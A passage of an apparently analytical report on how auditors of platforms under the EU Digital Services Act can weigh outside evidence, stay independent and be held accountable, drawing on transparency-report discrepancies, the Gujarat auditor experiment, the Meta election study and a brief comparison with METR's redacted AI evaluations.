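A simpler check is to compare figures that a company has published in different places. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) checked whether the figures in Instagram's first four transparency reports under the DSA added up within each report, matched the DSA Transparency Database, and changed plausibly over time.

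In the reports, the named categories often added up to much less than the total. Instagram's first report listed 76.3 million removals, but only 4.9 million were in named categories. The gap may have an innocent explanation, because the total included "other violations" and the first report had no category for spam. In the second report, spam made up 29.6 million of the 37 million removals.

Instagram's total removals fell from 76.3 million in the first report to 6.8 million in the fourth, and the reports did not explain why. The 91 percent drop could mean that users posted less spam, that Instagram moderated less, or that it counted differently. Without knowing which, an auditor can't tell whether moderation got better or worse.

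The comparison with the database produced the strangest result. It concerned how many accounts Instagram had terminated.

| Transparency report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

If the database had only left out some kinds of termination, its total should have been lower in every period. Late entries could explain part of the reversal, because the totals for all three periods combined differ by only about 13 percent. The wording may also matter, since Instagram used "account terminations" in its reports and "account restrictions" in the database. An auditor could settle this by tracing a few hundred terminated accounts through both systems.

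The Commission introduced standard templates for the reports in July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first standardised reports of eight platforms with the database. The comparison covered actions that platforms took on their own initiative against posts or accounts that broke their rules. Instagram's two figures now nearly agreed, at 55.9 million in the report and 53.1 million in the database. The earlier problem was with account terminations, a different measure, so this doesn't prove that Instagram fixed it.

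Other platforms had much larger gaps. Snapchat reported 19.8 million actions but had only 0.7 million in the database, LinkedIn reported 4 million but had 0.15 million, and X reported 20.9 million but had none. YouTube's figures for advertisements matched closely, but for everything else it reported 30 million actions and had 0.17 million in the database. Gaps this large almost certainly come from different reporting practices rather than counting errors, but anyone who relied on the database alone would be badly misled about these services.

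Even perfect agreement between the reports and the database would show only that they are consistent, not that the figures are true, because companies supply both. If a faulty program leaves a million removals out of both, the totals will still match. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a second check, which uses the platform's posts and moderation records to work out what the database entries should have been and compares them with the real ones. Outside researchers would need data access under Article 40 for this, but an auditor could do it now.

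Sometimes public statistics are enough to expose a problem. YouTube reported 47 million monthly signed-in users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Trujillo and his colleagues added 8.5 million businesses and 2 million foreign tourists as possible users, and YouTube's figure was still 65 percent higher than the total. Google notes in its report that privacy limits on tracking people across devices may cause overcounting. That explanation is plausible, but an auditor should then treat any other YouTube figure calculated per user with caution.

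### An undated slide deck

Suppose someone sends the auditor twelve slides with the platform's logo. According to one slide, 40 percent of the accounts that users report for grooming children are still active a week later. The slides have no date, and the sender does not reply to questions.

The auditor can often work out the date from the contents. If another slide gives the number of users in Germany as 21.3 million, the auditor can look for the month in which the company's statistics show that number. Names of features and teams may narrow the date further. The auditor can also ask for all presentations on child safety from the past three years, since the company must keep the documents behind its risk assessments for that long.

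If the slides are two years old, they are weak evidence about the current audit period, but the auditor can check whether the company's later risk assessments mentioned the problem. To find out what happens now, the auditor should take all grooming reports from a recent month and count how many of the reported accounts were still active a week after the report. It must also check how many of those reports were justified, because an account reported by mistake ought to stay active.

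If the company can't find the slides, the auditor shouldn't assume that they are either fake or genuine. The auditor can run the count whether or not they are genuine.

### An advocacy group's small test

Suppose an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism reports 20 posts to a platform, and 14 stay online. The organisation then announces that the platform "ignores 70 percent of antisemitic hate".

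The group chose the 20 posts, perhaps because they were especially shocking or were borderline cases it wanted to highlight. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. The auditor should ask for the links and look up what happened to each report. Some posts may be offensive but lawful, in which case the group and the platform disagree about the rules, and the platform did not ignore the reports.

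The auditor should also ask whether the group ran other tests. If the platform leaves half of such posts online, a test of 20 posts has about a 6 percent chance of finding 14 or more still online. If the group runs five tests and publishes only the most striking one, the chance that the published test shows 14 or more rises to about 26 percent. This can happen without dishonesty, since people naturally publish the result that seems most important.

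To check the claim, the auditor can draw several hundred reports of antisemitic posts at random from the platform's records and have two qualified people judge each post without knowing what the platform decided. If the platform handled nearly all of them correctly, the group's claim is wrong as a general statement, though the 14 posts may still deserve another look.

### A platform-funded study

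Suppose a platform gives its auditor a university study showing that a bedtime reminder reduced teenagers' night-time use by 15 percent. The platform paid for the study and supplied the data.

Under ISA 500, an auditor must consider the competence and objectivity of a *management's expert*, a specialist whose work a company uses to prepare its accounts. The standard mentions financial interests, personal relationships and other services for the company as possible threats to objectivity. For this study, the auditor should also ask who chose the research question, whether the platform could have prevented publication, and whether it paid for other studies that remain unpublished.

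The data behind a study deserve as much attention as its funding. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention problems with two research collaborations with Meta. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in the data Meta had provided. In the other, on Facebook's recommender system and political polarisation, critics pointed to differences in how the algorithm behaved before and during the study. Neither case proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone, but faulty data can lead even honest researchers to the wrong conclusion.

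The result may also mean less than it seems to. If the study included only teenagers who switched the reminder on, they may already have wanted to sleep earlier and might have cut their night-time use without it. And if one teenager in ten uses the reminder, a real 15 percent reduction in that group would lower night-time use among all teenagers by only about 1.5 percent. To test the effect, the auditor can ask the platform for data on teenagers to whom it offered the reminder at random and compare them with those who did not get the offer.

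A platform-funded study should get more weight when its result is unwelcome to the platform. If the same researchers had found that the reminder did nothing, that finding would be hard to attribute to the platform's funding.

### An anonymous tip about one country

Finally, suppose an unsigned email claims that nobody at the platform reviews reports in Lithuanian at weekends. The auditor can't ask how the sender knows or whether they have a grudge. But the claim is specific, and it concerns the platform's duty to deal with reports of illegal content in good time.

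The auditor can start with published figures. Platforms must now report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that X gave figures for only 7 of the 24 languages. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Even complete figures would not show who was working on a Sunday, so the auditor will also need the platform's internal records.

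An auditor who receives a tip that a platform leaves Saturday's Lithuanian reports until Monday should request data on when each report arrived and when someone dealt with it, for all languages and the whole year. A request this broad protects the sender of the tip and lets the auditor compare languages. If the Lithuanian reports from Saturday wait until Monday while Latvian and Estonian ones take three hours, the tip is probably right. If all three take three hours, the auditor should check that a person dealt with them, not just an automatic reply, and can then drop the claim.

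The auditor also has to set its materiality threshold with small countries in mind. If Lithuania accounts for 0.6 percent of the platform's reports in the EU, and the platform normally handles 99 percent of weekend reports on time, then handling no Lithuanian weekend reports on time would lower the EU-wide figure only to about 98.4 percent, and an auditor who looked only at that average would see nothing wrong.

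## Independence and accountability of auditors and their sources

An auditor who knows how to weigh a leaked memo may still go easy on a client that can hire a different auditor next year. Researchers, campaigners and reporters also depend on others for money, data or legal protection. How much outside evidence improves an audit depends partly on what happens to auditors and their sources when they report problems, and on who can hold them accountable for mistakes.

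### Who pays, who selects and who controls

An auditor's independence depends on who pays for the audit, who selects the auditor, and who controls the data and the publication of the results. A professor who takes no money from a platform may still have to ask the platform for every table she analyses.

| | Who pays | Who selects | Who controls data and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA auditors | The platform | The platform | The auditor can demand data and writes its own conclusions, but the platform publishes the report and may remove confidential passages |
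| Academics | Universities, public funders, foundations, sometimes platforms | Researchers choose their subjects, and funders choose among the projects | Platforms and regulators control internal data; researchers usually decide what to publish |
| NGOs | Foundations, governments, members | The NGO itself | The NGO, if it collected the data |
| Journalists | Readers, advertisers, owners, donors | Editors | Sources decide what to hand over, and editors decide what to print |

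None of the four is independent in every respect. Auditors have by far the best access, but the company they examine selects and pays them. Journalists choose their own targets, but Google and Meta have given money to newsrooms. An auditor should know whether a newsroom has received such money before relying on its report about either company.

Knowing who depends on whom also helps an auditor guess which way a bias might run. A campaign group that depends on donations has a reason to exaggerate a problem, while a firm that hopes to renew its contract with the platform has a reason to understate it.

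### What the DSA leaves to the platform

Article 37(3) of the DSA bans fees that depend on the audit's result, restricts the other services an auditor may sell to the platform, and limits consecutive audits to ten years. It also requires auditors to have proven expertise in risk management and proven "objectivity and professional ethics", according to the legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. In a recital to the audit regulation, the European Commission says that auditors may subcontract work that needs special expertise. The subcontractors must also be independent, but the firms can meet the technical expertise requirement collectively.

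No public body has to approve the platform's choice of auditor. A platform can keep the same auditor for at most ten years, but there is no minimum term, so it can quickly replace one it finds too critical. X replaced its auditor after one critical report. Liesenfeld, the legal scholar who studied the weight of research under the DSA, noted that the law has no other real safeguard against an auditor that is too lenient.

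The restriction on other services in Article 37(3) of the DSA covers only those related to the matters under audit. EY has long audited the financial accounts of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the article doesn't prevent it from auditing their platforms too. A firm in that position could lose much more than one DSA contract if it fell out with the client, though this doesn't show that EY was lenient.

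Platforms and auditors can also discuss how critical a report will be. Deloitte notes that audit firms and platforms both asked for the change that left compliance benchmarks to management. It also says that management and "their chosen auditor" can explore what kind of comment the auditor makes on those benchmarks, and when. Auditors in every field discuss their findings with clients, often for good reasons such as correcting errors, but in a DSA audit the users affected by a benchmark have no part in that conversation.

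Before any company had published a DSA audit, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms would impose their own standards, and that ambitious research methods could be lost to subcontracting and tight deadlines. The first rounds largely fit that prediction, since accounting firms did most of the audits and relied heavily on documents. It is hard to say how much of this came from who paid for the audits and how much from the firms' habits.

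### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides the best evidence on what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. Factories that could pollute heavily had to hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

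| | Ordinary system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20 percent of the measurements without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

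Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of factories in the ordinary system. At these factories, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Auditors in the experiment were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading below the limit.

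Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the researchers assigned them than when a factory hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come merely from picking more honest firms.

The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70 percent of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off its utilities. For factories less than 50 percent over the limit, the figure was below 10 percent.

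Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show the effect of assigning auditors alone. Pay for accuracy seems to have had its own effect, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began.

Gujarat's rules already resembled the DSA's, and some were stricter. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of a firm that filed false reports. These safeguards did not prevent the false readings, which is a reason not to expect much from the DSA's ten-year limit.

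The comparison with Gujarat is weaker in other respects. The usual price there was too low to pay for proper measurements, but there is no sign that DSA auditors work at a loss or invent data. A second team can measure the same chimney a week later and expect a similar result, but it can't measure "civic discourse" that way. The Gujarat method would work best for repeatable checks, such as whether a sample of advertisements appears in an archive or whether a user's choice of feed stays switched on.

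An auditor also needs time to learn how a large platform works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work is this complex. They acknowledge that large audit firms in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but note that this has not reliably kept financial audits honest in the United States.

### "Independence by permission"

Academics can lack control over a study even when they take no money from the company involved. In 2020, Meta and outside academics began a joint study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. The first four of about seventeen planned papers appeared in July 2023. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta said that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that it had not paid them.

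Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the official observer of the 2020 US election research partnership between Meta and academics. He spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. In an article in *Science*, he called the work rigorous and trustworthy but described it as "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

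Meta paid for the study, but the outside academics took no money for themselves and hired their own assistants and press officers. Wagner doubts that researchers at poorer institutions or in poorer countries could afford to do the same.

Meta limited the project to the United States. The academics came from Social Science One, an earlier scheme for sharing Facebook data, so Meta had arguably already vetted them.

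The academics had the final say on research design and interpretation, but they never held the raw data on individual users. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them invent new features to test.

The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, because another team had a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding, but either way the team had done its study without the data.

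Meta's staff also suggested which papers to finish first. These papers covered experiments that the staff expected to show small effects, and many headlines then suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. The order had an innocent explanation, because these experiments were the quickest to analyse. Still, a company can influence public debate through the order in which papers are published, even if it doesn't change their content.

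A more serious dispute arose over one of the four papers, in which the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly gave some Facebook users a chronological feed and compared it with the usual algorithmic one. They reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had changed its algorithm during the experiment. Around the election, the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible.

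Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset to measure how often people viewed news from different outlets. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24 percent in a period that began on election day, 3 November, and overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the temporary measures might explain a considerable part of the reported difference.

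The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the measures could have affected a little over half of it. If they cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24 percent from 3 November onwards, that share would have been roughly 32 percent below the chronological feed's without them, instead of 41 percent. The true figure could differ a lot, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of false stories after the vote may have hidden part of the measures' effect. On these numbers, Facebook's normal algorithm still shows a smaller share of untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the difference is smaller than the paper suggested.

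Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. They could point to this fair caveat in their defense, but readers could not learn from it that the ranking system had changed partway through the experiment.

The academics had registered their plans in advance so that nobody could accuse them of adjusting the analysis to fit the results. Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know the timing and effects of most of the 63 measures. An auditor who receives a study made with a platform's help should ask the platform for a dated list of everything it changed during the study. The critics' work also depended on Meta's permission, because Meta supplied their data, and it has not updated that dataset since 2022.

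### Funding and political pressure

Outsiders who refuse platform money need other funding. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* calls for funding that does not depend on what platforms want to buy. Public money is the obvious alternative, but it makes outsiders dependent on governments. EDMO, the European network of fact-checkers and researchers, receives EU funding, so a platform can object that the network is not independent of the authority that supervises the platform. An auditor can answer that objection by checking the network's data, as it would check the data in a study funded by a platform.

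Governments can also withdraw funding. In April 2025, the US National Science Foundation announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if it thought the research could be used to restrict free speech. A European university with an American partner may lose half of a joint project this way, even if the EU has no objection to the project.

The US government has also acted against individuals. On 23 December 2025, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans' opinions. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA. The other four ran organisations that collect evidence about online harm:

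- Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had already sued;
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates the reliability of news sites;
- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online.

Ahmed lived in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

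People can reasonably disagree with these organisations about what counts as hate speech. An auditor should check a group's definitions before using its numbers, but a visa ban is not evidence that the numbers are wrong.

The bans may affect which evidence reaches an auditor. A researcher with family in the United States or a US grant may not want the platform to see their name in the audit report's list of outside parties, and so may decline to talk to the auditor. Nobody can count how often this happens. If it becomes common, auditors will hear mostly from people with little to lose in the United States, who may not have the best evidence.

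### Who answers when an auditor gets it wrong

*Accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Publishing a report isn't enough to make an auditor accountable, because readers who find a mistake may have no way to force the auditor to reply.

Suppose a university team shows that adults can get around a platform's block on messages to children. It sends the study to the auditor, who ignores it and concludes that the block works. The team has no right to an explanation, and neither do the children's parents, who have no contract with the auditor. The platform could complain but has no reason to, because the conclusion is in its favor.

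The Commission can demand information from an auditor and fine it for a false or incomplete answer, but the DSA sets no penalty for a careless audit. Professional bodies can discipline accountants, though not every DSA auditor is an accounting firm. EY's audits did not mention that Facebook and Instagram failed to keep users' choice of feed. When a Dutch court dealt with that failure, its order bound Meta but not EY.

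Suppose a study of children's accounts is wrong because the researchers accidentally set the accounts to an adult age, and an auditor relies on it to reach a negative conclusion. The platform can object before the report is final, reject the recommendation in its public reply, and hire a different auditor next year. The researchers may have to correct their paper, and a company may sue them.

An auditor risks much more by relying on bad evidence than by ignoring good evidence. This could explain much of the silence about outside sources in the published audits, even if every auditor is honest. Large penalties for missing a study might make matters worse, since auditors could respond with even more disclaimers. Requiring them to explain how they handled outside evidence would be less risky.

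Companies need a chance to answer, because they may know at once, for example, that a test account had the wrong age. An auditor can give the company a short deadline to respond to an outside claim and record the answer next to its own conclusion. The right to reply should not let the company delay the audit. In the Meta election project, the company wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the papers came out. The academics objected, and Meta waited. Wagner thought parts of the statement went beyond what the papers showed, so readers were better off having both at the same time.

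According to Liesenfeld, a company that ignores a convincing study can also breach its legal duty to assess risks diligently. She doesn't expect companies to search every journal, but the more severe and probable the risk, the sooner she thinks a company should respond, possibly before its next yearly assessment.

She suggests that the Commission or national regulators keep a database of studies by vetted researchers, which companies could be expected to check. This would also help with auditors, because an auditor that missed a study in the official database could hardly argue that it was too obscure. But her argument matters in practice only if the Commission chooses to open a case, and neither the researchers nor the auditor can compel it to.

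### What researchers learn about the use of their work

Researchers often hear nothing after they submit evidence. In *Risks come not just from technology*, Marsh (2025), AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, told the Commission that many NGOs feel able to present evidence but don't know how it affects enforcement. Many academics don't know how to approach the Commission. Marsh also credited officials with reading new research and contacting its authors.

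The lack of feedback affects what people study. If groups can only guess what the Commission needs, many will choose prominent subjects such as social media during elections. The Commission may then receive many studies of election posts and none on a risk it doesn't know about. As Marsh points out, the Commission could not solve this by announcing its preferred topics, because it can't ask for evidence about risks it hasn't noticed.

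Marsh accepts that too much openness has risks, and a company under investigation could benefit from knowing which evidence the Commission finds persuasive. He proposes discussions with vetted participants where secrecy is necessary. The Commission could also tell each contributor, after a case is over, whether it used their work. It did this in effect in its decision against X, which discusses Paul Bouchaud's study of the advertising archive in detail, but the public can read that decision only because a US congressional committee released it.

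The Commission, by contrast, now seems to be relying less on outside groups. Scott reports that senior officials have told civil society groups to expect a smaller role in specific cases, as the Commission does more of the investigating itself to prepare for court appeals. This is reasonable, since evidence that officials collect themselves is easier to defend. But if outside groups lose influence on the Commission's cases, it matters more whether auditors listen to them.

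### When the evidence is missing from the report

The public can check an auditor's reasoning only if it can see the evidence. Under the DSA, a company that removes passages from the public version of an audit must send regulators the full text and its reasons for the removals. The public version of the 2025 audit of the Google Play app store is labeled "Non-Confidential Version" (Google, 2025). Readers can tell from the label that a fuller version exists, but not whether any of the conclusions depend on the missing material.

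METR, the non-profit that also investigated the incident at OpenAI, assessed Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude. After METR's staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

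METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information from the published report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers progress faster. METR had secured the right to state whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

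METR was thus fairly independent financially, but not in terms of control. Anthropic defends this arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. The company also bars evaluators from owning its shares.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about AI risk, argues that a young field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to trust an evaluator's private judgement. Her argument applies to DSA audits too. If an auditor concludes that a platform's protection of minors is "effective" and the platform removes the figures behind that conclusion, the next auditor learns nothing about what counts as effective.

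A report can be unflattering even when the audited company controls the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written under the same terms, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A DSA auditor could adopt METR's practice of marking each conclusion that rests on removed evidence and describing in general terms what is missing. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics go further and want stronger oversight of what platforms remove, as well as access to the full reports for vetted researchers. Limiting access to these researchers would protect trade secrets better than full publication, but so few have been approved so far that it would not have helped anyone yet.

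### Four possible reforms

The problems of selection, payment and silence call for different remedies. The cheapest is a public log in which the auditor lists the outside evidence it received or found, and explains what it did with each item. For the platform with the faulty message block, part of the log might look like this:

| Evidence | What the auditor did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| University test of the message block | Ran its own test with 59 pairs of accounts | The study was specific and recent, and the researchers shared their method |
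| Newspaper article about that test | Did not count it separately | It contained no new observations |
| NGO report on 20 hateful posts | Did not use its percentage; sampled 400 user reports instead | The NGO had chosen the posts itself |

If the auditor received 200 items and spent 45 minutes on each entry, the log would take 150 hours, a modest amount of work for an audit of a company with tens of millions of users. The university team would learn what the auditor did with its study and why, and could object publicly if the reason was poor.

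An auditor's log of outside evidence could attract hundreds of near-identical submissions from campaigners or a platform's supporters. The auditor could group these and answer them once. Confidential sources are harder to handle, because even a vague entry might help a company identify the employee who gave a tip. The auditor should leave such tips out of the log and cite the company records that it found with their help.

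The other reforms would change more, but they would also cost more.

| Reform | What it would change | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published log | Auditors would have to explain why they ignored evidence | Staff time | Auditors could write empty reasons such as "not material" |
| Central fund | Platforms would pay into a pool, which would pay the auditors | Administration, plus extra money if the pool also funds outside research | A platform that still chose its auditor could still replace a critical one |
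| Assigned auditors | A public body would choose the auditor | A selection office, and time for new auditors to learn each system | Few firms may be qualified, and one may be assigned to a service it knows poorly |
| Oversight board | A regulator could inspect auditors' work and punish careless audits | Permanent expert staff | It is a lot of machinery for 28 services, and could encourage box-ticking |

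The United States has had an oversight board for financial auditors since 2002. Duflo and colleagues describe it as a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Its creation did not change who chooses and pays the auditor. A European board for DSA audits would probably have to borrow staff from the Commission or national regulators. According to Scott, the national regulators' expertise varies widely between countries.

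A central fund would need a reliable source of money. The yearly fee that platforms pay for the Commission's supervision is an obvious model, but Scott notes that six technology companies have challenged it in court. They would probably fight a second fee too.

The Gujarat results support combining reforms. Assigned auditors without a central fund might still negotiate their fees with the platform, and neither change would reveal a careless audit unless someone repeated part of the work. The Commission could start with these repeat checks. The DSA already allows it to appoint outside experts to help monitor platforms, and each year they could repeat a few simple checks from every audit. Asking ten auditors to show that a sample of advertisements is in the archive would be much cheaper than replacing the system, and it would give auditors a reason to do the check properly the first time.

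An opportunity to propose such changes opened on 4 December 2026, when the Commission asked for evidence on how the DSA has performed. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* gives the closing date as 22 January 2027, so the period is seven weeks, one more than Scott reported. The announcement lists several provisions that the evaluation will cover, including complaint systems and codes of conduct, but not audits. The list is not exhaustive, so people can still write about audits. The Commission plans further consultations before it finishes the evaluation, which it aims to do by November 2027.

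Scott expects little from the exercise, partly because the Commission recently reviewed its competition rules for large technology companies and concluded that they were working well. Assigning auditors or paying them from a central fund would almost certainly require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the DSA. The Commission could add the log to its own audit regulation without such an amendment, unless Parliament or the Council objected. Auditors could also start keeping a log voluntarily, if their contracts with the platforms allow it.
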